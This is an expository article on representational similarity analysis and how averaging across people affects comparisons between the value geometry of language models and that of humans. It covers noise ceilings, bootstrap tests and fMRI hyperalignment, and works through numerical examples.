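# Individual differences in representational geometry when the values of AI models are compared with those of people

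## What does it mean to compare the values of a model and a person by their geometry?

The representational geometry of a set of items is the set of distances between a person's or a machine's encodings of them. Neuroscientists developed the idea to compare brains with one another and with computer models of perception. AI researchers have since applied it to values, the things people consider important or right, such as fairness or loyalty. If a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) and people both treat freedom as close to creativity and far from obedience, a researcher may call the model human-like, or aligned with people, in that respect. The comparison covers only how values relate to one another, not which of them the model or the person would act on. "People" also usually means an average over many participants.

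### Representations, distances and matrices

A representation is the pattern a system uses to encode one item. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the pattern is a list of readings, one for each small cube of brain tissue (voxel). In a language model, it is a list of the activation levels of its internal units. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat such a pattern as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so two items that evoke similar activity lie close together.

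Take an invented brain region with only two voxels, and a person who reads four words in the scanner. "Fairness" evokes the readings (1, 1), "freedom" (4, 1), "loyalty" (4, 5) and "security" (1, 5). The straight-line distance between freedom and security is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The same sum for the other pairs fills a table:

| | Fairness | Freedom | Loyalty | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
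| Freedom | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Loyalty | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Security | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Researchers call this table of distances, which is laid out like the mileage chart in a road atlas, a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). For this person, fairness is close to freedom and loyalty is close to security, but freedom and security are far apart. The diagonal is zero and the two halves mirror each other, so *n* items give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct distances, which is six for four values and 45 for ten.

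Straight-line distance is one way to measure how far apart two patterns are. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) also lists correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the patterns, and Mahalanobis distance, which first rescales the space to even out the noise. The choice matters somewhat because correlation distance, for instance, ignores how active a region is overall and keeps only the shape of the pattern.

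Now take a model with two internal units, whose readings are (−0.2, 1.4) for fairness, (1.6, 3.8) for freedom, (−1.6, 6.2) for loyalty and (−3.4, 3.8) for security. These four points are the person's four points rotated about the origin, so all six distances between them exactly match those in the table. The distances match even though the individual numbers look unrelated to the voxel readings and there is no reason to pair the first unit with the first voxel rather than the second.

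Researchers compare distances between activity patterns, rather than the raw activity, because model units have no natural counterparts among voxels, and one person's voxels have no exact counterparts in another person's brain. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), the paper that introduced the method, started from this problem. A matrix of distances avoids the need for counterparts. Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole set of patterns doesn't change the matrix, as Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) point out in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*. However, the matrix doesn't show which neuron or unit did what.

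Representational similarity analysis (RSA) then correlates the entries of two matrices. Suppose a second person, without being scanned, rates how different the four values are on a scale from 0 to 10: fairness and freedom 7, fairness and loyalty 5, fairness and security 8, freedom and loyalty 9, freedom and security 4, loyalty and security 6. This person sees freedom and security as the most similar pair, perhaps because they think people need to feel safe to be free. The ratings and the brain matrix have different units, but this doesn't matter if we correlate only the rank order of the distances, as Nili and colleagues recommend when there is no reason to expect a linear relation. The rank correlation between the two people is about −0.48, but a correlation based on six distances means very little. Studies therefore use more items (Nili and colleagues demonstrate the method on 92 images,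 which give 4,186 distances) and shuffle the item labels many times to check how often a correlation at least as high occurs by chance.

### Two theories of what people value

Building a matrix of values requires a list of values, and hundreds of studies have taken theirs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for those close to one) and universalism (care for all people and for nature).

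The ten values form a circle because acting on one can help or hinder acting on another. Seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence, but it is compatible with seeking status, so achievement sits next to power. Stimulation conflicts with tradition because pursuing novelty undermines custom. The closer two values are on the circle, the more similar the motives behind them. Two axes summarize the arrangement. One runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and the other from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism has elements of both openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports support for this structure from samples in 67 nations.

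Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed from the 2000s on, starts from moral judgment instead of life goals. It holds that people's moral intuitions rest on a few foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a later candidate. People differ in how much weight they give to each. Researchers usually group care and fairness together, as concerned with individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity together, as concerned with keeping groups united. The theory does not arrange the foundations in a circle.

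The two theories can differ on a single cell of the matrix above, such as the one comparing fairness and loyalty. In Schwartz's scheme, fairness falls mostly under universalism and loyalty under benevolence, which are neighbouring categories, but moral foundations theory puts fairness and loyalty in different groups. So whether a model that represents them as dissimilar looks human-like depends partly on which theory the researcher used.

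Both theories also distinguish value priorities, meaning how important each value is to a person relative to the others, from value structure, meaning which values go together and which conflict. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) measured both in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. They split the ten values into 19 and asked 6,059 people in ten countries how much they resembled the people in 57 one-sentence portraits. To measure priorities, they subtracted each person's average rating from all of that person's answers, because some people rate everything highly. On the six-point version of the scale, caring for close others averaged 5.41 and power through wealth averaged 3.05. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also uses priorities. It describes each respondent to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, by ten numbers, one for the strength of each Schwartz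 value.

Structure is independent of these levels. If everyone in the sample had rated wealth a full point higher, its priority would have risen but its correlations with the other values would have stayed the same. So two populations can have the same circular structure and opposite priorities. The same is true of a single matrix. A distance of 5 between freedom and security shows that the two are far apart, but not which one the person would give up. A model could therefore match a person's value structure perfectly and still choose differently every time.

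Neuroscientists also use "value" to mean the reward that a person or animal expects from an option, such as a sip of juice or ten dollars. Reward value puts options on a common scale so that the chooser can pick the highest. A brain region that tracks reward value may have little to do with whether a person cares about loyalty.

### Three sources of a human value geometry

The human matrix can come from one person's fMRI data. The participant reads about or thinks of each value in the scanner, and the researcher computes the distances between the resulting activity patterns, as in the two-voxel example. The matrix is specific to that person but quite noisy, because fMRI measures neural activity only indirectly, through blood flow.

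An individual's geometry can also come from that person's judgments of how similar the values are, which are cheaper to collect. These judgments reflect how the person thinks the values are related, which may differ from how the brain region under study encodes them.

Most published maps of human values come from a third source, correlations between importance ratings across many people. If people who rate power highly also tend to rate achievement highly, the two values count as close. Schwartz and colleagues drew their map from such correlations using multidimensional scaling, which places items on a plane so that the distances between them reflect how strongly they correlate. The map for the six-point scale uses ratings from 3,250 people. It largely followed the predicted order, except that benevolence and universalism had swapped places. This swap appeared at least partly in all 15 samples.

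A map of this kind is a property of a population. A respondent who fills in the questionnaire once gives one rating per item, and a correlation cannot be calculated from a single pair of ratings. The map also does not record what respondents think about the values. If everyone in a town gave identical ratings, the ratings would not vary between people, so the correlations between values would be undefined and no map could be drawn. Each resident might still have firm views on which values conflict.

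Even where people do vary, the correlation between two values across people can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each person. Suppose three people rate freedom and security on three days, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first rates freedom 1, 2 and 3 and security 3, 2 and 1. The second rates freedom 3, 4 and 5 and security 5, 4 and 3. The third rates freedom 5, 6 and 7 and security 7, 6 and 5. The correlation within each person is −1, but their personal averages are (2, 2), (4, 4) and (6, 6), which have a correlation of +1. All nine pairs of ratings together have a correlation of +0.6, and a map based on that figure would put freedom and security close together. The covariance in pooled data is the sum of the covariance between people's averages and the average covariance within people, and neither part constrains the sign of the other. A survey that questions each person only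 once cannot separate the two parts.

Such reversals also occur in real data. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) gives the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have more practice, but any given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) reviews cases closer to values. One study repeatedly measured extraversion and neuroticism, and found that the two dimensions that described differences between people did not capture how those same people varied over time. In simulations, a population could look one-dimensional in a survey even when every person in it varied along two, three or four dimensions.

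Fisher and colleagues compared groups with individuals in six datasets and found that the variation around the average was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. The gap may differ for values, because the measures were mostly moods, along with heart rate and avoidance of people or activities, and many of the participants had a psychiatric diagnosis. Values probably shift less from day to day than moods do. Whatever the size of the gap, finding the circle across people doesn't show that it holds within a single person, so that claim needs separate evidence.

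### The model's side

Each human source has a counterpart in a model. Internal activations correspond to brain patterns. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) takes a direction in a model's activation space for each of Schwartz's ten values and measures how closely the directions align. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also extracts a direction for each value, then reduces the directions to two dimensions and fits them to Schwartz's circle by Procrustes alignment, which rotates one set of points to match another as closely as possible. When a researcher asks a model how similar two values are, its answers correspond to a person's judgments.

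An equivalent of correlations across people is harder to get from a model, because one model is not a population and something has to make its answers vary. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) prompts a model to favour particular values, has it fill in a Schwartz questionnaire and correlates the answers over a simulated population. These correlations fitted the human ones better when the make-up of the simulated population drew on human data, as one would expect if such correlations depend on who is in the sample. Another way to get variation is to run the model repeatedly. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses Q-sorts, in which the respondent ranks a set of statements within a fixed grid, a task that a model can do many times. Treating each run as a separate respondent, though, assumes that a model's runs differ from each other in the way that people do, which needs to be justified.

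It is easy to compare unlike things, such as the geometry of activations inside a single model and the Schwartz circle, which is a statistic of a population. Agreement between them is still informative, because it shows that the model has learned something about how values go together among people. Disagreement is harder to interpret. *Internal Value Alignment* found that security and self-direction point in similar directions inside a model and took this as a conflict with the human value system. But the second person in the example above, for whom freedom and security belong together, would differ from the circle in a similar way.

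Comparing brain patterns with activations, or judgments with judgments, removes that mismatch but usually leaves another, because researchers tend to average the human matrices before making any comparison. Mattoni, Fisher and colleagues (2025) observe in *Group-to-individual generalizability and individual-level inferences in cognitive neuroscience* that much of their field focuses on group averages and associations between people, even where its theories concern processes within a person. Averaging is reasonable because single scans are noisy. In a simulation where 12 subjects had the same true geometry and differed only in noise, Nili and colleagues found that the group-average matrix came closer to that geometry than a single subject's matrix did. The simulation did not test averaging across people whose true geometries differ.

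Participants may not share a common geometry. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) acknowledge that the geometry of a given brain area may vary from person to person, and they design measures that downplay this variation to highlight the area's function. This is sensible for vision, because two people who see the same cup presumably compute much the same thing. With values, however, the variation may be a disagreement about what matters. Averaging participants' matrices before comparing them with a model removes that disagreement, so researchers cannot distinguish a model that resembles most people from one that resembles an average nobody holds.

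## What does averaging across people do to a representational geometry?

Researchers average across people mainly because individual measurements are noisy. Suppose everyone has the same true geometry and each person's matrix is that geometry plus random error. Averaging *n* matrices keeps the shared geometry and divides the variance of the error by *n*. If the error has the same variance as the true distances, one person's matrix correlates with the true geometry at √(1/2), or 0.71, while the average of 12 people's matrices correlates with it at √(12/13), or 0.96. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for repeated recordings, √(*s*²/(*s*² + *e*²/*n*)), where *s*² is the variance of the signal and *e*² is the variance of the noise.

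Averaging raises model scores for the same reason, often steeply. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (Tan and Deng, 2026) compared computer vision models with electrical activity recorded from the scalps of people looking at photographs of Berlin streets. Across 61 participants and 55 scenes, the matrix of the best model, DINOv2, had an average correlation of 0.098 with the participants' own matrices but 0.390 with their mean matrix. Averaging also makes models easy to rank, because each model gets one score against a single human reference.

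Averaging across people is sound if they differ only by noise, or if the researcher only wants to know what they have in common, but it is much less sound if their true geometries differ and the researcher wants to know whether a model resembles people.

### Two people who disagree

Suppose two people, P and Q, rate how different the four values from the earlier example are, and their ratings contain no error.

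| Pair | P | Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and freedom | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Fairness and loyalty | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Fairness and security | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Freedom and loyalty | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Freedom and security | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Loyalty and security | 3 | 3 | 3 |

P groups freedom with security, and Q groups it with loyalty. In the average, freedom is equally far from both, and fairness is equally far from the other three values. Neither person sees the values that way, and nobody could tell from the average that P and Q disagree.

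The first step in correlating the columns is to subtract the mean of 4 from every entry, which gives (2, 0, 1, 0, −2, −1) for P, (0, 2, 1, −2, 0, −1) for Q and (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) for the average. The products of matching entries in P and Q add up to 2, and the squares in each of those two columns add up to 10, so the correlation between P and Q is 2/10 = 0.2. The squares in the average add up to 6, and its products with either person's entries also add up to 6, so its correlation with each person is 6/√(6 × 10) ≈ 0.775.

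Now score two models. One has a matrix equal to the average, and the other has a matrix equal to P's.

| Model's matrix | Score against the average | Score against P | Score against Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the average | 1.0 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Equal to P | 0.775 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The model that reproduces one of the two people exactly scores 0.775, lower than the model with the perfect score, which matches neither person exactly. A reader can't tell from that 0.775 that the model fits one person perfectly and the other hardly at all.

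When the groups are unequal in size, the average is closer to the larger one. With nine people like P and one like Q, the average is (5.8, 4.2, 5, 3.8, 2.2, 3), which correlates at 0.994 with P and 0.30 with Q. A model that matches this average represents the majority very well but misrepresents one person in ten, and its developers would have no reason to suspect this.

The general case follows from splitting each matrix into a shared part, *S*, and a differing part, *D*, so that P = *S* + *D* and Q = *S* − *D*. Here, after subtracting the mean, *S* is (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) and *D* is (1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0). When the two people's distances are equally spread out, *S* and *D* are uncorrelated. Writing *s*² and *d*² for their sums of squares (6 and 4 here), the correlations are:

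- between P and Q: *r* = (*s*² − *d*²)/(*s*² + *d*²)
- between the equal-weight average and either person: *s*/√(*s*² + *d*²), which equals √((1 + *r*)/2)

The average therefore resembles individual people much more than they resemble each other. Even if P and Q had unrelated geometries (*r* = 0), each would correlate at 0.71 with their average.

If a proportion *p* of the group is like P and the rest are like Q, the average is *S* + *mD*, with *m* = 2*p* − 1. Its correlation with P is (*s*² + *md*²)/√((*s*² + *m*²*d*²)(*s*² + *d*²)), and its correlation with Q is the same except for a minus sign before *md*² in the numerator. In an evenly divided group, *m* is zero and the disagreement cancels. In the nine-to-one group, *m* is 0.8, so the average keeps most of P's side of the disagreement and is taken as the human view.

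Averaging can also produce distances that can be drawn to scale when an individual's cannot. Q rates fairness as 4 from freedom, freedom as 2 from loyalty and fairness as 6 from loyalty, so freedom has to lie on the straight line between the other two. Security, at 5 from fairness and 3 from loyalty, would then have to be about 2.5 from freedom, but Q puts it at 4. The average ratings can be drawn to scale, with freedom, loyalty and security forming a triangle with sides of 3 and fairness above it, 5 from each corner.

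Ashby, Maddox and Lee found in *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* (1994) that a standard spatial model often fits averaged similarity ratings very well even when it fits none of the individuals. They suspected that averaging makes the data more symmetrical. A spatial map of averaged judgments is therefore weak evidence that any one person's judgments have that geometry. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging*, Shi Xian Liew and colleagues described similar mistakes in decision-making research, where ignoring individual differences led to inappropriate inferences.

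### Three places to average

Researchers can average at three points, and the choice affects what they lose.

Researchers can average people's responses before computing distances, but this can erase a contrast that each person sees. Suppose one person rates the importance of free speech 9 out of 10 and public order 1, and another person does the reverse. Each puts the two items 8 points apart, but both items average 5, so the distance between them in the averaged data is zero. With brain data, averaging voxels that don't match between brains can also erase a geometry that both people share.

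Averaging the matrices avoids this. Both people in the free speech example have a distance of 8, so the mean distance is also 8. But the averaged matrix no longer shows that they ranked the items in opposite orders, and where their distances differ, it contains a compromise, as with P and Q. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* compares group-averaged matrices built from how well a classifier could tell each pair of images apart.

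The remaining option is to score the model against each person separately and then average the scores. Nili and colleagues built their toolbox around this approach, and Tan and Deng's figure of 0.098 comes from it. It keeps every person's matrix intact, so researchers can look at the individual scores before averaging them. For the model equal to P's matrix, the individual scores are 1.0 and 0.2, and their mean is 0.6. A reader who sees only 0.6 can't distinguish this model from one that scores 0.6 with everybody.

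### The noise ceiling

A mean score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing how high a score was possible. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the score the true model would achieve given the data. The usual procedure, from Nili and colleagues, gives upper and lower bounds on this ceiling.

To compute the upper bound, the researcher puts everyone's distances on a common scale, either by converting them to ranks or by standardizing them to the same mean and spread, and then averages the rescaled matrices. The upper bound is the mean correlation between each person's matrix and this average. No single matrix can have a higher mean correlation, because the average lies at what Nili and colleagues describe as the centre of the cloud of individual matrices. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) gives the version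 for rankings, where averaging everyone's ranks and ranking the result produces the best compromise.

This bound overestimates the true model's score because the average includes each person's own data, along with its noise. For the lower bound, the researcher leaves one person out, averages everyone else, correlates the left-out person's matrix with that average, repeats this for each person and takes the mean. The result tends to be too low because an average of a limited number of other people is still noisy.

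How generous the upper bound is depends on the number of people, *n*. If *r̄* is the average correlation between two different people's matrices, the upper bound is √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r̄*)/*n*). When the matrices are pure noise, *r̄* is about zero, but the bound is still about 1/√*n*. Tan and Deng checked this on recordings from just before each picture appeared. With 61 participants the formula gives 0.128, which matches the upper bound they found, while their lower bound was 0.000. They therefore measured their models against the lower bound, which was 0.193 once the pictures were on screen. DINOv2 reached 51% of that bound.

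The word "noise" is misleading here because the ceiling depends only on how much people's matrices agree, so real disagreement lowers it just as measurement error does. Ten people like P and ten like Q, all with error-free ratings, give an upper bound of 0.775 and a lower bound of 0.747. Twenty people who all share a single geometry give the same bounds if their measurements are so noisy that any two of their matrices have a correlation of 0.58. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, give two reasons why the ceiling is below 1, variability between subjects and noise. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones*, an fMRI study, goes further and counts individual differences as a kind of measurement noise.

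Repeating the measurement would distinguish the two groups of twenty, because only members of the divided group would agree perfectly with themselves. Corrections for unreliability build on this idea. But many experiments don't allow repeated measurements. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), for instance, no participant saw the same stimulus twice, so the researchers had to estimate the ceiling from differences between participants, which combine noise and disagreement.

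Schütt and colleagues explain that the data cannot statistically reject a model that is "at ceiling". In the divided group, the model equal to the average reaches the ceiling because it is the best single compromise between P and Q, but it is still wrong about all twenty people. Nili and colleagues advise researchers whose best model reaches a low ceiling to improve their experimental technique. That is good advice for the noisy group, but better technique would not raise the ceiling in the divided group.

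A model that can make a different prediction for each person can score above this ceiling. Maier and colleagues study encoding models, which predict brain responses from features of the stimulus and which researchers usually fit to each participant separately. When people's brains differ, correlating each person with the average of the others gives a ceiling below the score such a model could reach, however many people take part. Maier and colleagues point out that RSA doesn't have this bias when it uses one prediction for everybody. In the divided group, 0.775 is the highest mean score a single matrix can reach, while a model that produced P's matrix for P and Q's for Q would score 1.0.

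Scoring a model against each person separately, as is common in RSA, gives individuals no more weight in the ranking of models than scoring it against an averaged matrix. If researchers standardize the matrices before averaging them, a model's mean individual score equals its score against the average multiplied by the upper bound of the ceiling. For the model equal to P, that is 0.775 × 0.775 = 0.6, the mean of 1.0 and 0.2. The upper bound is the same for every model, so both methods rank the models in the same order. Researchers can see whom a model fits only from the spread of the individual scores.

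### What recent studies report

Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, used fMRI data from 170 people thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. They computed each person's correlation with each language model separately, divided it by a ceiling estimated for that person, and reported the median. A ceiling for each person is better than a shared one if it reflects only the reliability of that person's data. But a median can hide a minority even more than a mean can. In the group of nine Ps and one Q, the model equal to P has a mean score of 0.92 and a median of 1.0.

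In the same study, Ismayilzada and colleagues separated the brain responses behind more creative answers from those behind less creative ones. Once the models had begun generating answers, a version of Llama 3.1 trained for creativity aligned positively with the first set but showed no reliable positive alignment with the second, a difference that a single median over all the data would have hidden.

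In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students rate sentences, some of them sarcastic, idiomatic or full of slang, on 40 questions such as whether the sentence was sarcastic. Each student rated only about 32 of the 240 sentences, so no student has a complete matrix, and the human matrix combines many people's ratings. For a human baseline, the researchers split the participants at random into two halves and correlated the halves' matrices. In their first study, the correlations were between 0.95 and 1.00, which they took as an upper bound for the models. GPT-4 scored roughly 0.50 to 0.85.

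A high split-half correlation shows that the average is stable, not that people agree. Suppose 100 people similar to P and 100 similar to Q took part. A random half would contain close to 50 of each, so the averages of the two halves would typically correlate at about 0.99. Yet anyone from the first group and anyone from the second would still correlate at only 0.2. GPT-4's shortfall reflects a real difference from the pooled ratings, but the split-half baseline doesn't show how large a typical student's shortfall would be.

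### New people and new stimuli

A result averaged across people also may not generalize to new items. A common way to compare two models is to take the difference between their scores for each participant and test whether it is reliably above zero. Schütt and colleagues point out that this test only supports conclusions about new people who see the same items. Tan and Deng found that DINOv2 scored reliably higher than CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, when they tested across participants (*p* = 0.008), but not when they allowed for the choice of scenes (*p* = 0.13). The ranking would probably hold for new viewers of the same streets, but there is little evidence that it would hold for new streets.

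Researchers use the bootstrap to estimate how much the choice of items matters. They draw items at random from the ones they measured, allowing repeats, until they have a set of the original size. They rebuild the matrices for this set, score the models again, and repeat the process many times (2,000 in Tan and Deng's study). The variation in the scores indicates how much a new set of items would change the result. Researchers leave out the distance between an item and its own copy, which is zero for every person and model and would inflate every model's score.

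Resampling people and items together counts the noise three times, whereas resampling either alone counts it once. Schütt and colleagues correct for this with three bootstraps, one over people, one over items and one over both. If *V* is the variance of a model's score in each, the corrected variance is approximately 2(*V*(people) + *V*(items)) − *V*(both), which counts the variance from people, items and noise once each. The noise term also includes any tendency of a model to do well for particular people on particular items, so here too some individual differences are counted as noise.

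Tests that ignore the choice of items can often find a difference between models where none exists. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good over 1,000 items, then tested them on smaller samples of those items. With 40 simulated participants, tests that considered only the variation between people wrongly declared a winner 60% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. Adding participants raised the error rate, because the tests then measured more precisely the chance advantage one model had on the sampled items. The corrected bootstrap kept the error rate below 5%. In other simulations, its estimates were accurate with at least about 20 people and 40 items.

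Value studies often have far fewer than 40 items, which isn't necessarily a problem. Schütt and colleagues mention a study of finger movements that included all five fingers, so there were no others to generalize to. A researcher who makes claims only about Schwartz's ten values could argue the same. But that argument doesn't apply to the sentences or scenarios used to represent those values, because many others would have worked equally well.

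Resampling participants mostly reproduces the mix of people who took part, which limits how well it can test generalization to new people. In the group of nine Ps and one Q, the model equal to P has a mean score of 0.92. Its mean score would be 0.60 in an evenly divided population, but only about one in 600 bootstrap samples of the original ten people would contain five or more Qs. Averages of value scores within a country depend on the mix of respondents in the same way. A statistical model of how matrices vary from person to person would help, and a Bayesian version of these tests would require one, but Schütt and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they did not have one.

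## How can one person's brain responses be matched to another's?

A dissimilarity matrix lets researchers compare two brains without pairing their voxels, but they still have to decide which patch of each brain to compare. To answer some questions, they also need the response patterns themselves, such as whether other people's responses to a new word predict a particular person's response.

Researchers usually begin with anatomical alignment, warping each brain so that its folds line up with those of a standard brain. This works reasonably well for large areas, but Feilong, Nastase and colleagues (2018) note in *Reliable individual differences in fine-grained cortical functional architecture* that the position of an area that responds to a category such as faces can vary between people by millimetres or even centimetres. Within an area, the patterns of activity match even less well. The average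 activity of a large patch is enough to tell whether someone is looking at a face or a house, but telling one face from another requires the fine pattern, which is arranged differently in each brain.

Averaging anatomically aligned brains blurs fine detail. Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, showed 18 people a 63-minute nature documentary and used words describing the scene to predict the response at each vertex (a point on the cortical surface, the counterpart of a voxel). When they trained a model on 17 anatomically aligned people and tested it on the eighteenth, its predictions lost much of the spatial detail captured by a model trained on that person's own data.

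Misalignment can also create false differences. *Effects of connectivity hyperalignment (CHA) on estimated brain network properties* raises this risk for comparisons of both individuals and subgroups. For example, two people who think about loyalty in the same way will look different if the same pattern of brain activity is a few millimetres away in one of them.

### Rotating one person's responses onto another's

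Suppose three people each have two voxels and think about three values in the scanner.

| | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Freedom | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Loyalty | (0, 4) | (−4, 0) | (−1, 0) |

A's and B's readings form the same triangle, with sides of 3, 4 and 5, but B's is turned by 90 degrees. C's triangle has a different shape because C's readings for loyalty and fairness are much closer together.

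Person A's readings form a matrix *A* with one row per value and one column per voxel, and person B's form a matrix *B* in the same way. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the matrix *R* that minimizes the sum of squared differences between *AR* and *B*, ‖*AR* − *B*‖². *R* can only rotate or reflect, so *R*′*R* = *I*, where *R*′ is *R* with its rows and columns swapped.

Rotation doesn't change the length of any row, so the sum of squares equals ‖*A*‖² + ‖*B*‖² − 2 tr(*R*′*A*′*B*), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first two terms are constant, so the best *R* maximizes the trace. The singular value decomposition factors *A*′*B* into *U*Σ*V*′, where *U* and *V* are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace reaches its maximum, the sum of the entries of Σ, when *R* = *UV*′.

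For A and B, *A*′*B* has the rows (0, 9) and (−16, 0). Its singular values are 16 and 9, and *UV*′ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn. This turn moves A's freedom from (3, 0) to (0, 3) and A's loyalty from (0, 4) to (−4, 0), which are their positions in B.

For A and C, the singular values are 9 and 4, but *R* is the same quarter turn. It moves A's pattern for freedom onto C's, but A's pattern for loyalty lands at (−4, 0), 3 units from C's. The rotation has removed the difference in where the patterns lie but not the difference in geometry, so the distance between fairness and loyalty is still 4 for A and 1 for C.

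### Hyperalignment

Matching each pair of people separately would take 190 alignments for a group of twenty, so researchers usually align everyone in a group to a common template. Hyperalignment does this by repeated Procrustes rotation. In *Hyperalignment*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) define the template as *M* = (1/*N*) Σ *BᵢRᵢ*, the average of the *N* people's rotated data, and choose the rotations *Rᵢ* that minimize the differences between each *BᵢRᵢ* and *M*.

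The template and the rotations depend on each other, so the procedure alternates between them. Van Uden and colleagues took one person's responses to the film as the first reference and rotated a second person's responses onto it. They averaged the two, rotated a third person's responses onto the average, and continued until they had included everyone. They then aligned everyone's responses to the resulting template, averaged them again to get the final template, and computed one last transformation for each person. With these, predictions trained on 17 other people recovered the lost spatial detail and were generally more accurate than predictions trained on the person's own data, probably because 17 people supply much more data than one.

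The template is still an average. If C is the reference in the example, loyalty is at (−2.5, 0) in the template, which is 2.5 from fairness. Neither A nor C has that distance between the two values. Each person's rotated data keep that person's own distances, so a researcher loses them only by analysing the template instead of the individual data.

Rotating a whole hemisphere at once could mix signals from the front and back of the brain. Van Uden and colleagues therefore computed rotations within overlapping discs, or searchlights, each with a radius of 20 mm and about 610 vertices, and summed the rotations into one matrix per hemisphere. In *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding*, Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion (2026) regard the balance between matching function and preserving anatomy as the core problem of such methods. Their method, SpectralOT,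 builds the geometry of the cortex into the alignment.

Searchlight hyperalignment sums overlapping local rotations, and the sum is not itself a rotation, so the method preserves local distances only approximately. It also moves information across the borders of each patch. Haxby and colleagues point out that rotation within a fixed region cannot change how well two people's geometries correlate, yet searchlight hyperalignment raised that correlation by 46% to 75% on average in studies that used films. They conclude that anatomical alignment had matched patches with somewhat different functions.

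That is plausible, but the procedure favours similarity by design. It moves signals into a patch from neighbouring cortex if they resemble other people's signals in that patch, and moves signals out if they better resemble other people's signals in the neighbouring cortex. A researcher measuring how much two people's geometries differ should prefer rotation within fixed regions, or at least report results from both methods.

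Hyperalignment comes in two versions. The response-based version matches patterns evoked by the same moment of the same film, so everyone has to see the same thing. The connectivity-based version describes each vertex by how strongly its activity correlates with activity in a set of regions elsewhere in the brain, and matches those profiles. It works even on people lying in the scanner with no task. In one film dataset that Haxby and colleagues summarize, the two versions gave similar results:

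| | Anatomical | Response-based | Connectivity-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of geometries between people | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Correlation of connectivity profiles between people | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Film segments identified from other people's responses | 1.0% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

Chance accuracy on the identification task was below 0.1%. Even after alignment, the geometries correlated at only about 0.3. These figures don't show how much of the remaining gap is noise and how much is real difference between people.

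### The shared response model

Basic hyperalignment keeps as many dimensions as there are voxels. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, keep far fewer. They write each person's data as *Xᵢ* = *WᵢS* + *Eᵢ*, where *Xᵢ* has one row per voxel and one column per time point, *S* holds *k* time courses that everyone shares, *Wᵢ* maps those time courses onto person *i*'s voxels, and *Eᵢ* is the remainder. The columns of *Wᵢ* are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

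In the simplest version, fitting alternates between two steps. With the *Wᵢ* fixed, *S* is the average of everyone's *Wᵢ*′*Xᵢ*. With *S* fixed, each *Wᵢ* is the Procrustes solution *UV*′, where *U* and *V* come from the singular value decomposition of *XᵢS*′. If *k* equals the number of voxels, *Wᵢ* is an ordinary rotation and preserves all the information in the person's responses. If *k* is smaller, the model drops the part of those responses that lies outside the *k* chosen directions.

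For A and C with *k* = 1, the best single shared feature follows freedom, on which they agree, and gives fairness and loyalty each a value of zero. The distance between fairness and loyalty, which was 4 for A and 1 for C, is therefore now 0 for both A and C.

Dropping dimensions often helps, because many are mostly noise. Chen and colleagues divided 16 people who had watched an episode of *Sherlock* into two random groups and correlated the groups' average responses. With 50 shared features, the correlation was 33% higher than after conventional smoothing of the brain images. But keeping only a few dimensions can also discard signal. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports high correlations between people over a wide range of dimensions, from those that carry the most variance to those that carry much less.

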